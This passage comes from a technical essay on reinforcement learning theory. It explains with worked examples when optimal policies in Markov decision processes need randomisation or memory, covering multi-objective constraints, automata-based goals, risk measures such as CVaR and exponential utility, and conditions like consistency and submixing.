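Only the last is a reward objective. Roijers and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent whose target is 3 for each of two rewards. The agent receives (0, 3) and then (3, 0), so its total meets both targets exactly, but each step alone misses one of them.

A randomised policy can be necessary for the first objective. Feinstein and colleagues use an example in which an agent goes left or right at the start, and this choice determines everything that follows. Going left gives an expected cost of γ/(1 − γ) of the first kind and zero of the second, and going right gives the reverse. With γ = 0.9, the two deterministic policies have expected costs of (9, 0) and (0, 9). Choosing by a fair coin flip gives (4.5, 4.5), which no deterministic policy attains. This result is Pareto-optimal, meaning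 that no policy can lower one cost without raising the other.

Suppose the two costs are pollution in two villages. The coin helps if the aim is to keep the larger *expected* cost low, because it reduces that cost from 9 to 4.5. It doesn't help if the aim is to keep the larger *actual* cost low, because one of the villages, each equally likely, still bears a cost of 9.

An objective of the second type, an expected score, never requires a randomised policy. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) cites the result that every policy is a mixture of deterministic policies that may use the whole history. The mixture's expected score is the average of theirs, so at least one of them scores at least as well as the mixture. But that deterministic policy may need memory even if the randomised one did not.

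Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau also show that, if only expected returns matter, drawing one of at most d + 1 deterministic stationary policies at the start is enough to match the d expected returns of any policy. With two returns, we can plot each policy as a point in a plane, and every point in a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners.

### What can replace the policy's own chance?

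*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that random choices are hard to explain and make the behaviour of a website or a self-driving car harder to reproduce and answer for. Pseudorandom numbers help only with reproducing the behaviour. An agent can sometimes get the same result as a randomised policy by changing its behaviour over time or by relying on randomness in the environment.

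Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by White with one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). At γ = 0.9, always taking the third action gives returns of (10, 10). Alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2), which is higher for both objectives. Choosing between those two with a fair coin at every step gives (15, 15) on average.

A deterministic schedule can do exactly as well as the coin. The agent tracks what share of the remaining discounted time it must spend on the first action to reach the target. It takes that action only when skipping it would leave too little time to do so. In this example, the method works for every target share if γ is at least 0.5. With a lower γ, the first step counts for more than all later steps together, so some target shares can't be reached.

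The agent with the patrol boat can use the same method. When it first reaches High, it has to hold for 50% of the remaining discounted time. If it harvests and climbs back, it spends two steps without holding, and the required share rises to 0.5/0.81, or 62%. Two more rounds raise it to 76% and then 94%. Another round would push it above 100%, so the agent now holds. After twelve steps of holding, the required share has fallen to 79%, which is low enough for the agent to harvest again. If it continues in this way for ever, it uses the boat for exactly 45% of discounted time and earns 16.1. This policy needs a clock but no randomisation. In the lake, the method works for any limit on holding as long as γ is at least about 0.62.

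Switching can't help in the example with two villages, because the first action can't be undone. Whether switching helps also depends on how one defines the objective. In the example from Bagatella and colleagues with one state and two actions, an agent with a clock can follow a deterministic schedule that divides the discounted time evenly between the actions if γ is at least 0.5, which maximises the entropy of the occupancy measure. But if the objective instead gave a bonus for the entropy of each choice, the agent would get no bonus for following this schedule, since every choice is certain given the time.

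**Randomness in the environment.** An agent can also base its choice on a random, otherwise irrelevant feature of the state. Suppose the agent at the lake reads a thermometer at every step, and the last digits of the reading are effectively a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent holds in High whenever this number is below 19/29, it divides its time between holding and harvesting as the randomised policy did. Its policy is still deterministic and stationary, because the reading is part of the state.

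An MDP is atomless if no single state ever has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action. In *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) prove a result for discounted atomless MDPs with bounded rewards. For any policy and any finite number of reward functions, some deterministic stationary policy achieves exactly the same expected returns from the given starting distribution. The agent therefore doesn't need to randomise to meet constraints on these returns or to reach a Pareto-optimal trade-off between them.

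A finite MDP is never atomless, so the result can only be approximate there. If the thermometer has ten equally likely readings, the agent can hold on six of them and earn 15.9, slightly less than 16.1. Holding on seven would break the limit. The thermometer does not help an agent that receives a bonus for the entropy of its choices, because the agent's action is certain once it has seen the reading.

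## Which objectives need memory, and how much?

An agent that can choose at random needs no memory if its objective depends only on the occupancy measure, which describes how the agent divides its time on average. The agent may need memory when the objective depends on what happens within a single trajectory. Some of these objectives require one bit of memory, and others require a count that grows without limit.

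### Two small examples

*Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2018) describes an agent with two actions, "try" and "idle". Each try produces a 1 or a 2 with equal probability, and idling produces neither. The agent succeeds if a 1 appears at least once and a 2 never appears.

The best plan is to try exactly once and then idle for ever, which succeeds with probability 1/2. A stationary policy can't do this, because it tries with the same probability p at every step. If p is zero, a 1 never appears, and if p is positive, the agent keeps trying for ever and eventually produces a 2. So every stationary policy succeeds with probability 0, whether or not it uses chance. One bit of memory, which records whether the agent has tried yet, is enough. A clock also works, since the agent can try at step 0 and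 idle afterwards.

In the second example, a clock doesn't help. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1, determined by a fair coin, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The objective is the mean of the total reward minus four times its variance. An agent that remembers the first reward can always choose the opposite, so its total is always 1, with no variance, and it scores 1.

Now suppose the agent ignores the coin and chooses 1 with probability p. Its total has a mean of 0.5 + p and a variance of 0.25 + p(1 − p), which gives a score of

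4p² − 3p − 0.5

This is −0.5 when p = 0 and 0.5 when p = 1. The curve bends upwards, so it is never above 0.5 in between. The best score without memory is therefore 0.5. The choice always comes at the same step, so the agent cannot tell from the time how the coin landed.

### When the past matters

For objectives that are expected scores, E[f(trajectory)], we can say when an agent may forget something. Take two histories, h and h′, that end in the same state. What happens next has the same probabilities after both, so the agent can treat them alike if f ranks their possible continuations in the same way. This is guaranteed if there are two numbers a and b, with b positive, such that for every continuation c

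f(h followed by c) = a + b × f(h′ followed by c)

A reward objective passes this test for any two histories of the same length, because past rewards only add a fixed amount to the return, so it needs at most a clock. (Exponential utility functions also pass the test, because past earnings only multiply the score.)

If an objective fails the test, the designer can add the relevant part of the past to the state. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the most general version of this. Let u(h) be the utility of the history so far. After each transition, the agent receives the change in utility:

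reward = u(history with the new transition) − u(history before it)

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the final history minus a constant. With a deadline there are finitely many histories, so we can treat each one as a state of a larger MDP. The classical theorem then applies, and some deterministic policy on these augmented states is optimal.

However, as Bowling and colleagues point out, calculating this reward requires complete memory of the history in general. Most objectives need much less.

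### Goals with stages

For the courier who has to collect a parcel at A and later take it to B, three memory settings are enough:

| Setting | After a visit to A | After a visit to B | After a visit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| no parcel | carrying | no parcel | no parcel |
| carrying | carrying | delivered | carrying |
| delivered | delivered | delivered | delivered |

This table describes a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many settings that switches between them according to fixed rules. We can join it to the environment by making each augmented state a pair of a location and a setting, such as "at the crossroads, carrying". The courier's location changes with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton then updates deterministically. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) calls the result the product of the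 MDP and the automaton.

We can show that a simple policy on these pairs is optimal by giving the courier a reward of 1 at every step after delivery and 0 at every step before it. The long-run average reward is then 1 if the courier ever makes the delivery and 0 if not, so its expected value is the probability of delivery. The product is a finite MDP, so some deterministic stationary policy on it maximises this average. On the original locations, this policy is deterministic and uses three memory settings.

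Suppose the courier starts at a crossroads between A and B and has to return there after each visit. With memory, it goes to A, comes back and goes to B, which takes three moves. A deterministic policy that looks only at the location fails because it always turns the same way. If the courier tosses a coin at the crossroads each time, it eventually succeeds with probability 1, but its probability of succeeding within three moves is at most 1/4. Chance helps here for the same reason as in problems with a hidden state, since a courier without memory sees only one half of each pair.

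**Temporal logic.** Designers can write such goals as formulas and let software build the automaton. In linear temporal logic, F means "eventually" and G means "always", so the courier's goal is F(A and F B). Hahn and colleagues give the example

(F G goal) and (G not trap)

which requires the agent to reach the goal area eventually and stay there, without ever entering a trap. These formulas belong to a larger class, the omega-regular goals, which includes every property of infinite sequences that a finite automaton can recognise.

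An infinite sequence has no last step at which to check the automaton's setting, so success has to depend on what happens infinitely often. A Büchi automaton accepts a sequence if at least one of its marked transitions occurs infinitely often. A deterministic Büchi automaton, which has only one possible update at each step, can't express every omega-regular goal. For example, it can't express "eventually stay in the goal area for ever".

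One solution is a more flexible acceptance rule. A Rabin automaton has pairs of good and bad sets of transitions, and it accepts if, for at least one pair, good transitions occur infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. A parity automaton gives each state a number and accepts if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Gimbert and Zielonka cite the result that every finite MDP with a parity condition has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. For an omega-regular goal, the agent therefore needs to remember only the current state of a suitable automaton.

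The try-or-idle objective looks similar to a parity condition, but it depends on which numbers appear at all. A single 2 makes the trajectory fail, whatever follows, so the agent must remember whether it has already taken the risk. A parity condition does not depend on any finite stretch of the past, so it needs no memory beyond the automaton.

Hahn and colleagues instead use a Büchi automaton that may guess before its marked transitions begin. For "eventually stay in the goal area", it guesses the moment after which the agent will never leave, then checks the guess. In the product, the agent makes this guess as an extra action. Automata that keep guessing are less suitable because the right guess may depend on future events that the agent can't foresee.

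When an automaton is joined to the environment, the policy that collects the most marked transitions isn't always the best. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to produce one every ten steps with a policy that produces one at every step but has a 50% chance of failing the goal. The first is better, although the second produces more marked transitions on average.

**Reward machines.** A reward machine is a finite automaton that gives rewards on its transitions. The courier's machine could give a reward of 1 when the setting changes from "carrying" to "delivered". If the machine then returned to "no parcel", the courier would have a reason to keep making deliveries, and discounting would give it a reason to hurry. The reward depends on the past if we look only at locations, but it is Markov on the product, so the classical theorem applies directly.

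### A running total

If the objective is the expected utility of the return, E[u(G)], the agent may need to know how much it has earned. With a deadline and no discounting, we can add the total so far, x, to the state and work backwards:

W(s, x, 0) = u(x)

W(s, x, k) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × W(s′, x + r(s, a, s′), k − 1)

where k is the number of steps left. The agent receives nothing until the end, when it receives the utility of its total. Some deterministic policy that looks at the state, the total and the clock is therefore optimal.

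Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a common way to express caution about bad outcomes. At level α, it is the mean return over the worst share α of outcomes, so with α = 0.5 it is the mean of the worst half. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, explain that one can't in general calculate CVaR from the transition probabilities and the CVaR of each next state, because one needs the whole distribution of the return.

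CVaR isn't an expected score, but we can write it as the best of many expected scores:

CVaR = max over t of ( t − E[shortfall below t] / α )

The shortfall below a target t is t − G if the return G is less than t, and 0 otherwise. In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used this formula to find optimal policies. They fix a target and add to the state the amount y that the agent still needs to reach it. The agent then minimises its expected final shortfall, which is an ordinary problem on the augmented state. Finally, they choose the target that gives the highest value of the formula.

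With a deadline and no discounting, each reward r simply reduces the gap from y to y − r. With discounting, the new gap is (y − r)/γ, because

y − (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) = γ × [(y − r₀)/γ − (r₁ + γr₂ + …)]

The expression in square brackets is the same problem one step later, with the new gap. The factor γ in front of it doesn't affect which action is best, so without a deadline the agent doesn't need to track the time.

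For example, suppose an agent receives 0 or 3 on a fair coin flip. The agent then chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal probability. It wants to maximise the mean of the worst half of outcomes.

| After a payment of 0 | After a payment of 3 | Four equally likely totals | Mean of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| sure payment | sure payment | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 1 |
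| gamble | gamble | 0, 4, 3, 7 | 1.5 |
| sure payment | gamble | 1, 1, 3, 7 | 1 |
| gamble | sure payment | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 2 |

The best policy uses memory and achieves 2, while no policy that ignores the first payment achieves more than 1.5, even if it chooses at random. The best target is 4. After a payment of 0, the agent is 4 short of the target. The sure payment would leave it 3 short, while the gamble leaves it 2 short on average, so it gambles. After a payment of 3, it is only 1 short, so it takes the sure payment and reaches the target. The policy's expected shortfall is 1, and the formula gives 4 − 1/0.5 = 2.

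This agent takes a risk when it is far behind and plays safe when it is close to its target, which may not be what people expect from a cautious objective. It must also keep the target it chose at the start. If it instead recalculates after the first payment and considers only the worst half of what is still to come, the sure payment is worth 1 and the gamble 0. The agent then always takes the sure payment and ends up in the first row, which is another case of time inconsistency.

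The same method works for variance, because the variance of G is the smallest value of E[(G − c)²] over all numbers c. Mean minus four times variance is therefore

max over c of E[G − 4(G − c)²]

In the first coin example, the best c is 1. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 then score −4, 1 and −2, so the agent aims for a total of exactly 1.

### A record of visits

The goal of visiting states evenly can mean two things. Let d be the shares of time that the agent spends in each state during one trajectory, and let f measure how even those shares are. One objective applies f to the expected shares, f(E[d]), and needs no memory. The other applies f to each trajectory and averages the results, E[f(d)]. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) call the first the infinite-trials objective and the second the single-trial objective.

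For a reward objective, f is linear, and the two are equal. For a curved f, they can differ greatly. Suppose a lift takes an agent to one of two rooms at random and then back to the hall, where the agent chooses a room for its second visit. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected time is the same in both rooms, which is perfect by the first standard. But in half of all trials it visits the same room twice, as would an agent following any other policy that ignores the first visit. An agent that remembers the first room and chooses the other divides its time evenly in every trial.

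Mutti and colleagues argue that many applications call for the single-trial objective. An investor, for example, runs a trading strategy once and cares little about its average performance over many imaginary runs.

They compared the best policies for the two objectives on three very small problems, with 1,000 runs of each:

- In the exploration problem, the agent has six steps to visit three states evenly. The best single-trial policy succeeds every time. The best policy for expected shares chooses at random in all three states and sometimes visits them unevenly.
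- In the imitation problem, the agent has twelve steps to copy an expert who spends 1/3 of the time in one state and 2/3 in another. The single-trial policy always matches these shares exactly, and the other policy sometimes misses them.
- In the investment problem, the agent has five steps to divide between safe and risky assets, and the aim is a high CVaR at α = 0.4. The single-trial policy responds to how its investments have turned out so far, and it does significantly better.

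In the exploration and investment problems, the best single-trial policy is deterministic and uses the history. The researchers chose the simplest problems they could, so the experiments show that the gap exists but not how large it is in realistic tasks.

They also prove an upper limit on the loss from optimising the wrong objective when f is applied to the combined shares from n trials. The limit is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of trials halves it. The proof assumes that f changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the shares. Entropy, the usual measure of evenness, doesn't strictly satisfy this, because its slope is infinite where a share is zero.

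For the single-trial entropy objective, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, prove that deterministic policies with memory are always sufficient and that policies without memory generally fall short of the optimum. They also prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. For example, if an agent has exactly as many steps as there are states, it must find a route that visits every state once to spread its visits evenly, and finding such routes is a well-known hard problem.

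If every step counts equally, the agent can remember how many times it has visited each state instead of the whole trajectory, because the order of visits doesn't affect the share of time spent in each state. With three states and six steps, there are 729 possible sequences of states but only 28 sets of visit counts.

Discounting removes most of this saving. In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026), the augmented state includes a running record, and a visit at step t adds γᵗ to it. Visits at different times add different amounts, so the record generally also shows their order, and it is as detailed as the history itself. Santos and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that searches ahead from the agent's current situation each time it has to act, rather than computing an action for every augmented state.

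The test used a grid of 100 squares, some of which could trap the agent, and a setting that controlled how strongly the agent avoided bad outcomes. A lower cost means the agent visited the squares more evenly. Over 128 runs, a nearly risk-neutral agent had an average cost of 0.167 and a worst cost of 0.93. A very cautious agent kept to the safe squares and had a higher average cost, 0.30, but a lower worst cost, 0.48.

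### When no finite memory is enough

Suppose the owner of the lake wants the highest possible average reward in the long run, but the fishing licence requires the stock to return to Low again and again, for ever. Holding in High for ever would average 2 but break this condition. Each visit to Low replaces two steps of holding, worth 4, with a harvest and a climb, worth 3, so it costs the owner 1. With one visit every n steps, the average is

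2 − 1/n

The owner can always do better by choosing a larger n. To average exactly 2, the owner can keep lengthening the gaps between visits, for example from 10 steps to 100 to 1,000. The visits never stop, but their share of the time shrinks to zero.

No policy with finite memory can do this. There are only finitely many pairs of lake state and memory setting, and under a fixed policy, any pair that recurs forever does so at a positive average rate. Visits to Low therefore take up a positive share of the time, which keeps the average below 2.

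*Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) studies the general form of this objective, which combines average reward with a parity condition. One application is a controller that shares a resource between two clients. It should respond quickly on average, but must eventually grant every request.

Their optimal policy switches between two deterministic stationary policies. In each round, the agent first follows a policy that leads to a required state, then one that earns the highest average reward. In round i, it follows the second policy long enough to bring the expected average reward for the round to within 2/i of the best possible value. The only extra memory it uses is a counter with no upper limit. In the lake example, a clock could replace the counter.

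If the owner will accept slightly less than 2, a finite memory is enough. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this holds in general, however small the margin. In the lake, chance can replace memory. An owner who harvests in High with probability ε and always climbs from Low keeps returning to Low and averages 2 − ε/(1 + ε), which is about 1.99 when ε = 0.01.

Chatterjee and colleagues also show that, when the agent can reach every state from every other and can satisfy the parity condition, a deterministic policy with finite memory is exactly optimal only if some deterministic stationary policy is also optimal. If no stationary policy reaches the best average, more memory settings can bring the agent closer to it, but no fixed number of settings will reach it.

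### The price of a larger state

Adding memory to the state restores the classical theorem for expected scores, at least when there is a deadline, but the state space can grow enormously. The table gives the approximate number of augmented states for an environment with ten states, 100 steps and whole-number rewards from 0 to 3.

| What the agent tracks besides the state | Augmented states |
|---|---|
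| nothing | 10 |
| the courier's three settings | 30 |
| a clock | 1,000 |
| a clock and the total reward so far | 150,000 |
| the number of visits to each state | more than 4 trillion |
| the full sequence of states | more than 10¹⁰⁰ |

The number of possible running totals stays manageable here only because the rewards are whole numbers, so many histories lead to the same total. Marthe and colleagues note that the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A designer can limit this growth by rounding the totals, but the resulting policy may be only approximately optimal.

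A larger state also doesn't remove the need for chance when the objective itself favours a mixture, as in the example with two villages.

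## Which objectives other than reward keep simple optimal policies?

In the two-village example, both deterministic policies are equally good, but tossing a coin to choose between them is better than either. This can't happen with a reward objective, because the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of the policies in it. Many other objectives also rule this out, and under them an agent with full memory doesn't need to randomise. Whether the agent can also do without memory depends on further properties of the objective.

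### Preferences that survive mixing

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, identify a property that is enough to make chance unnecessary. Their model, the direct preference process, has finitely many observations and actions and a deadline. The goal is defined by a ranking of probability distributions over trajectories instead of a reward. The next observation may depend on the whole history, just as a user's next message can depend on the whole conversation so far.

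The ranking has to meet two conditions. It must be a total preorder, which means that it can compare any two distributions and never goes round in circles. It must also be consistent. Write αA + (1 − α)C for the distribution that results from following A with probability α and C otherwise. Consistency means that if B is at least as good as A, then for every C and every α between 0 and 1,

αB + (1 − α)C is at least as good as αA + (1 − α)C

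Mixing two options with the same third option can never reverse a preference between them or break a tie, but it may turn a strict preference into a tie.

Minimising the larger of the two villages' expected costs isn't a consistent objective. The two deterministic policies tie, but mixing each equally with going right gives expected costs of (4.5, 4.5) and (0, 9), which don't tie.

If the ranking is a consistent total preorder, some deterministic policy is optimal, meaning that it is best after every history that can occur, not just from the start. The proof works backwards from the deadline. With no steps left, all policies are equal. Now suppose some policy π is best after every history with k − 1 steps left. At a history with k steps left, any rival policy's distribution is a mixture with one branch for each action and next observation.

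1. In each branch, replace what the rival would do next with what π would do. Since π is at least as good in that branch, consistency ensures that the whole mixture gets no worse.
2. We now have a mixture of first actions, each followed by π. There are finitely many actions, so one of them is at least as good as all the others. Replace the others with it, one at a time. Again the mixture gets no worse.

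The agent now takes one action with certainty and then follows π. The corresponding step in the classical proof was that a weighted average can't exceed its largest entry.

The same argument gives a test for optimality. A policy is optimal if, after every history, the agent can't do better by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. When the ranking comes from a reward, this test becomes the Bellman optimality equation.

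Consistency is sufficient but not necessary for a simple optimal policy to exist. Suppose someone wants a success probability of at least one half and doesn't care how far it exceeds that. Policies that succeed with probability 0.9 and 0.5 then tie. If we add a 40% chance of outright failure to each, the probabilities fall to 0.54 and 0.3, and only the first policy still meets the target, which violates consistency. Yet a deterministic policy that maximises the probability of success is still optimal.

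### Two rankings without a reward, and one without an optimal policy

Colaço Carr and colleagues give two examples of consistent rankings that no reward can express, even a reward that depends on the whole history.

The first involves an unacceptable risk. Any policy that can't lead to a catastrophe is better than any policy that can. Safe policies are ranked by an expected score, and risky ones only by their probability of catastrophe. Suppose two safe policies score 5 and 8. If we add a 1% chance of catastrophe to both, they tie, because their scores no longer matter. If we ranked all policies by expected score, the gap of 3 would shrink to 2.97 but wouldn't disappear.

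The requirement that an optimal policy be best after every history matters here. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that nobody can prevent, and the agent learns after one step whether it will happen. Viewed from the start, all policies that add no risk are equally good, including one that wastes every opportunity once the danger has passed. A policy that is best after every history must use those opportunities, and the theorem guarantees that such a policy exists.

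The second example is a tie-breaking rule. The agent maximises one expected score and uses a second score only to choose between policies that tie on the first. No single expected score can express this ranking. Suppose policies A and B tie on the first score, B is better on the second, and C is better than both on the first. With a single expected score, some mixture of A and C would tie with B. But under the tie-breaking rule, any mixture that includes C is better than B, and A alone is worse.

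A total preorder that isn't consistent may have no optimal policy in this strong sense. In an example from Colaço Carr and colleagues, restated here with buttons, an agent presses either X or Y, sees the result of a coin toss, and then does both once more. If it is certain that the trajectory begins with X and then heads, more presses of Y are better. Otherwise, fewer are better. At the start the agent can't be certain of heads, so the best plan is never to press Y. But if it presses X and sees heads, the best second press is Y. No policy is best at both points, so this is another case of time inconsistency.

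### When the agent can forget the history

The optimal policy in the theorem may depend on the whole history. Colaço Carr and colleagues also ask when a summary of the history, such as the last few observations, is enough. For deterministic policies, the condition is that whenever several histories of the same length have the same summary, at least one action must be best after all of them.

They state the same condition for randomised policies, but it isn't necessary for them. Suppose the agent cares only about whether success is possible, and two histories with the same summary require different actions. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss gives a positive chance of success after either history, so it is optimal, although no single action is best after both.

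The following three conditions are easier to check, and together they are sufficient:

- The summary and the next action determine the probabilities of the next observation.
- The agent can update the summary from the old summary, its action and the new observation.
- The ranking depends only on how often, on average, each pair of summary and action occurs, and it is a consistent total preorder on these frequencies. Different steps may have different weights.

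Some optimal deterministic policy then depends only on the summary and the current time step. This is because the frequencies for the whole trajectory split into a past part and a future part. The past part is the same whatever the agent does next, so it acts as the third option C in the definition of consistency. If one future is at least as good as another on its own, it is still at least as good once we include the past.

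In an MDP, the current state is a summary of this kind. Suppose an agent with a deadline first minimises its expected time in a forbidden area and then breaks ties by expected reward. It can act optimally using only the current state and the current time step, with no randomness or other memory.

### Tasks that never end

Without a deadline, we can't work backwards from the last step. For these tasks, Gimbert, in *Pure Stationary Optimal Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, considers payoff functions that assign a number to each infinite sequence of rewards or labels. He proves that an agent maximising the expected payoff in a finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary if the payoff has two properties:

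- It is **prefix-independent**, so adding or removing a finite beginning doesn't change it.
- It is **submixing**, so a shuffle of two infinite sequences never has a higher payoff than both of them. A shuffle interleaves the sequences and keeps the elements of each in order.

In a rough sketch of the proof, suppose the agent keeps returning to a state where it sometimes takes action a and sometimes action b. Sorting the stretches between visits by their first action shows that the trajectory is a shuffle of two others, one that always uses a in that state and one that always uses b. By submixing, the shuffle can't be better than both. If the agent eventually stops using one of the actions, prefix independence lets us ignore the time before that. The full proof also handles chance in the environment and removes the choices one at a time.

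Average reward satisfies both conditions if we define it as the highest level to which the running average keeps returning. At any step, the running average of a shuffle is a weighted average of the running averages of its two parts, so it can't exceed both. A parity condition also satisfies both conditions. The highest recurring number in a shuffle is the higher of the two parts' highest recurring numbers, so if both are odd, the shuffle fails too.

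Other payoffs depend only on the highest or the lowest reward that keeps recurring. *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2008) gives polynomial-time algorithms for both, and optimal policies are again deterministic and stationary. In the lake, alternating between climbing and harvesting maximises the highest recurring reward, at 3, while climbing and then holding maximises the lowest, at 2.

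The owner with the fishing licence needs unlimited memory. The payoff in that example isn't submixing, because the best policy, which holds for longer and longer stretches, is a shuffle of two worse sequences. One holds for ever and violates the licence, and the other alternates between harvesting and climbing and averages only 1.5.

Like consistency, Gimbert's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Discounted return isn't prefix-independent, because early rewards count the most, but it still has simple optimal policies. Average reward isn't submixing if we define it as the *lowest* level to which the running average keeps returning. For example, a sequence of zeros and ones can have blocks that grow so fast that its running average keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. This sequence and the one with zeros and ones swapped both have a payoff of 0, but taking one element from each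 in turn gives a sequence whose average converges to 1/2. Average reward defined this way still has deterministic stationary optimal policies, as the argument from Blackwell optimality showed.

*Submixing and Shift-invariant Stochastic Games* (2014) extends Gimbert's result to games in which two opponents take turns and see each other's moves. If the payoff is prefix-independent and submixing, the player who maximises it has a deterministic, stationary optimal policy, but the other player may need memory.

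Gimbert and Zielonka show that if each player has a deterministic stationary optimal policy in every one-player version of a game (an MDP), then each also has one in every two-player version. This result holds for general preferences over distributions, not only for expected payoffs. It is useful because MDPs are usually much easier to analyse than games.

### One memory for every environment

The courier who has to visit A and then B needs three memory settings, however large the map is. *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* (Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues, 2020) studies objectives like this, for which one finite memory is enough to act optimally in every environment. The memory may depend on the objective, but the same one works on any map because it updates based on labels such as "parcel" and "customer" rather than the states themselves.

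Gimbert and Zielonka published two conditions for environments without chance in 2005. Adding the same beginning to two sequences must never reverse a preference between them, and mixing different kinds of loop must never be better than every way of keeping to one kind. Neither of two opponents needs memory if and only if both the objective and its opposite meet these conditions.

The courier's goal fails the second condition. From the crossroads, the courier can take one loop to A and back or another to B and back. Repeating either loop forever does not achieve the goal, but taking the first and then the second does.

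Bouyer and colleagues adapt the two conditions to a given memory. The first now applies only to beginnings that leave the memory in the same setting, and the second only to loops that return the memory to its starting setting. The courier's first trip to A changes the setting from "no parcel" to "carrying", so it no longer counts as a loop. The adapted conditions hold exactly when the given memory is always enough.

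Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues (2021), in *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games*, prove a similar result for environments with chance. For any objective given by a payoff function, deterministic policies with a given memory are optimal in every finite MDP exactly when two conditions of this kind hold. For every omega-regular goal, a suitable automaton provides such a memory.

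Chance in the environment can greatly increase the memory an optimal policy needs. Suppose the agent wants its discounted return to be at least zero. In a deterministic environment, a stationary policy that maximises the return is enough. With chance, the agent wants to maximise the probability that its return is at least zero, and Bouyer and colleagues (2021) prove that no single finite memory is enough for every MDP. How much risk the agent should take depends on how far it is from its target, and this distance can take infinitely many values.

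Whether the same memory works in every environment also matters. In a game from Bouyer and colleagues (2020), the first player wins if a running total either grows to infinity or returns to zero infinitely often. In each one-player version, a finite memory is enough, but its size depends on the environment. With two players, the opponent can make the total arbitrarily high before letting the first player move. The first player must then count back down to zero, and no finite memory is enough to do this every time.

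### Utilities of the return

To optimise a measure of risk such as CVaR, the agent adds its past earnings to the state. Marthe and colleagues ask when it can avoid this and use ordinary backward induction, with a deadline and no discounting. They identify two necessary properties:

- Mixing two distributions of returns with the same third one must never reverse a preference, because backward induction averages over next states.
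- Adding the same amount to every return must never reverse a preference, because backward induction adds the immediate reward.

For measures that vary continuously with the distribution, the first property implies that the objective is an expected utility E[u(G)], by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Under the second property, shifting all returns by c must leave every choice between gambles unchanged, so the ratio of slopes u′(x + c)/u′(x) must be the same for every x. If the ratio is 1, u is linear, and otherwise it is exponential.

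Linear and exponential utilities are the only ones that backward induction can optimise exactly in every MDP. Marthe and colleagues show that this holds even for distributional reinforcement learning, which tracks the whole distribution of the return, though such algorithms may have other advantages.

We can write exponential utility on the same scale as the rewards:

U = (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)]

A negative λ makes the agent cautious, a positive λ makes it seek risk, and as λ approaches 0, U approaches the expected return. The backward recursion is

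W(s, k) = max over a of (1/λ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(λ[r(s, a, s′) + W(s′, k − 1)])

where k is the number of steps left. Some optimal policy is therefore deterministic and needs only the state and a clock. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) adds that such a policy can also be optimal for every later part of the problem, which isn't generally true for other measures of risk.

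In the earlier example, the agent receives 0 or 3 and then chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble on 0 or 4. With λ = −1, it values the gamble the same as a sure payment of about 0.68, so it declines. If λ is above about −0.61, it accepts. In both cases, the first payment doesn't affect the choice, whereas the agent that maximised CVaR gambled only after receiving 0.

**Why discounting brings back the clock.** With a discounted return and no deadline, a reward objective needs no clock, but exponential utility does. At step t,

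exp(λG) = exp(λ × discounted rewards so far) × exp(λγᵗ × (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + …))

The first factor is fixed, so the agent can ignore it. But the second contains λγᵗ in place of the λ that an agent starting afresh would have. As t grows, λγᵗ approaches zero, so a cautious agent becomes less cautious.

For example, suppose an agent with λ = −1 and γ = 0.9 can choose between the sure payment and the gamble at every step. It takes the sure payment at steps 0 to 4, when λγᵗ is below −0.61, and gambles from step 5 on. If it reset t to 0 at step 5, it would take the sure payment again, so the plan is also time-inconsistent.

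One way to avoid the clock is to change the objective. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) applies the risk measure at every step instead of once to the total return:

V(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + (γ/λ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(λV(s′)) )

This objective has a deterministic stationary optimal policy. With λ = −1, the agent in the last example would take the sure payment at every step.

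*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how strongly the recursive objective can discourage risk. A safe action gives a reward of 0. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the reward is −10 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, always taking the risk has an expected return of about 0.92, so an agent maximising expected return takes it. Under the recursive objective with λ = −0.1, taking the risk has a value of about −47.6, so the agent chooses the safe action.

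### Which property gives which guarantee

Each row gives a sufficient condition. "No" under chance means that some optimal policy is deterministic.

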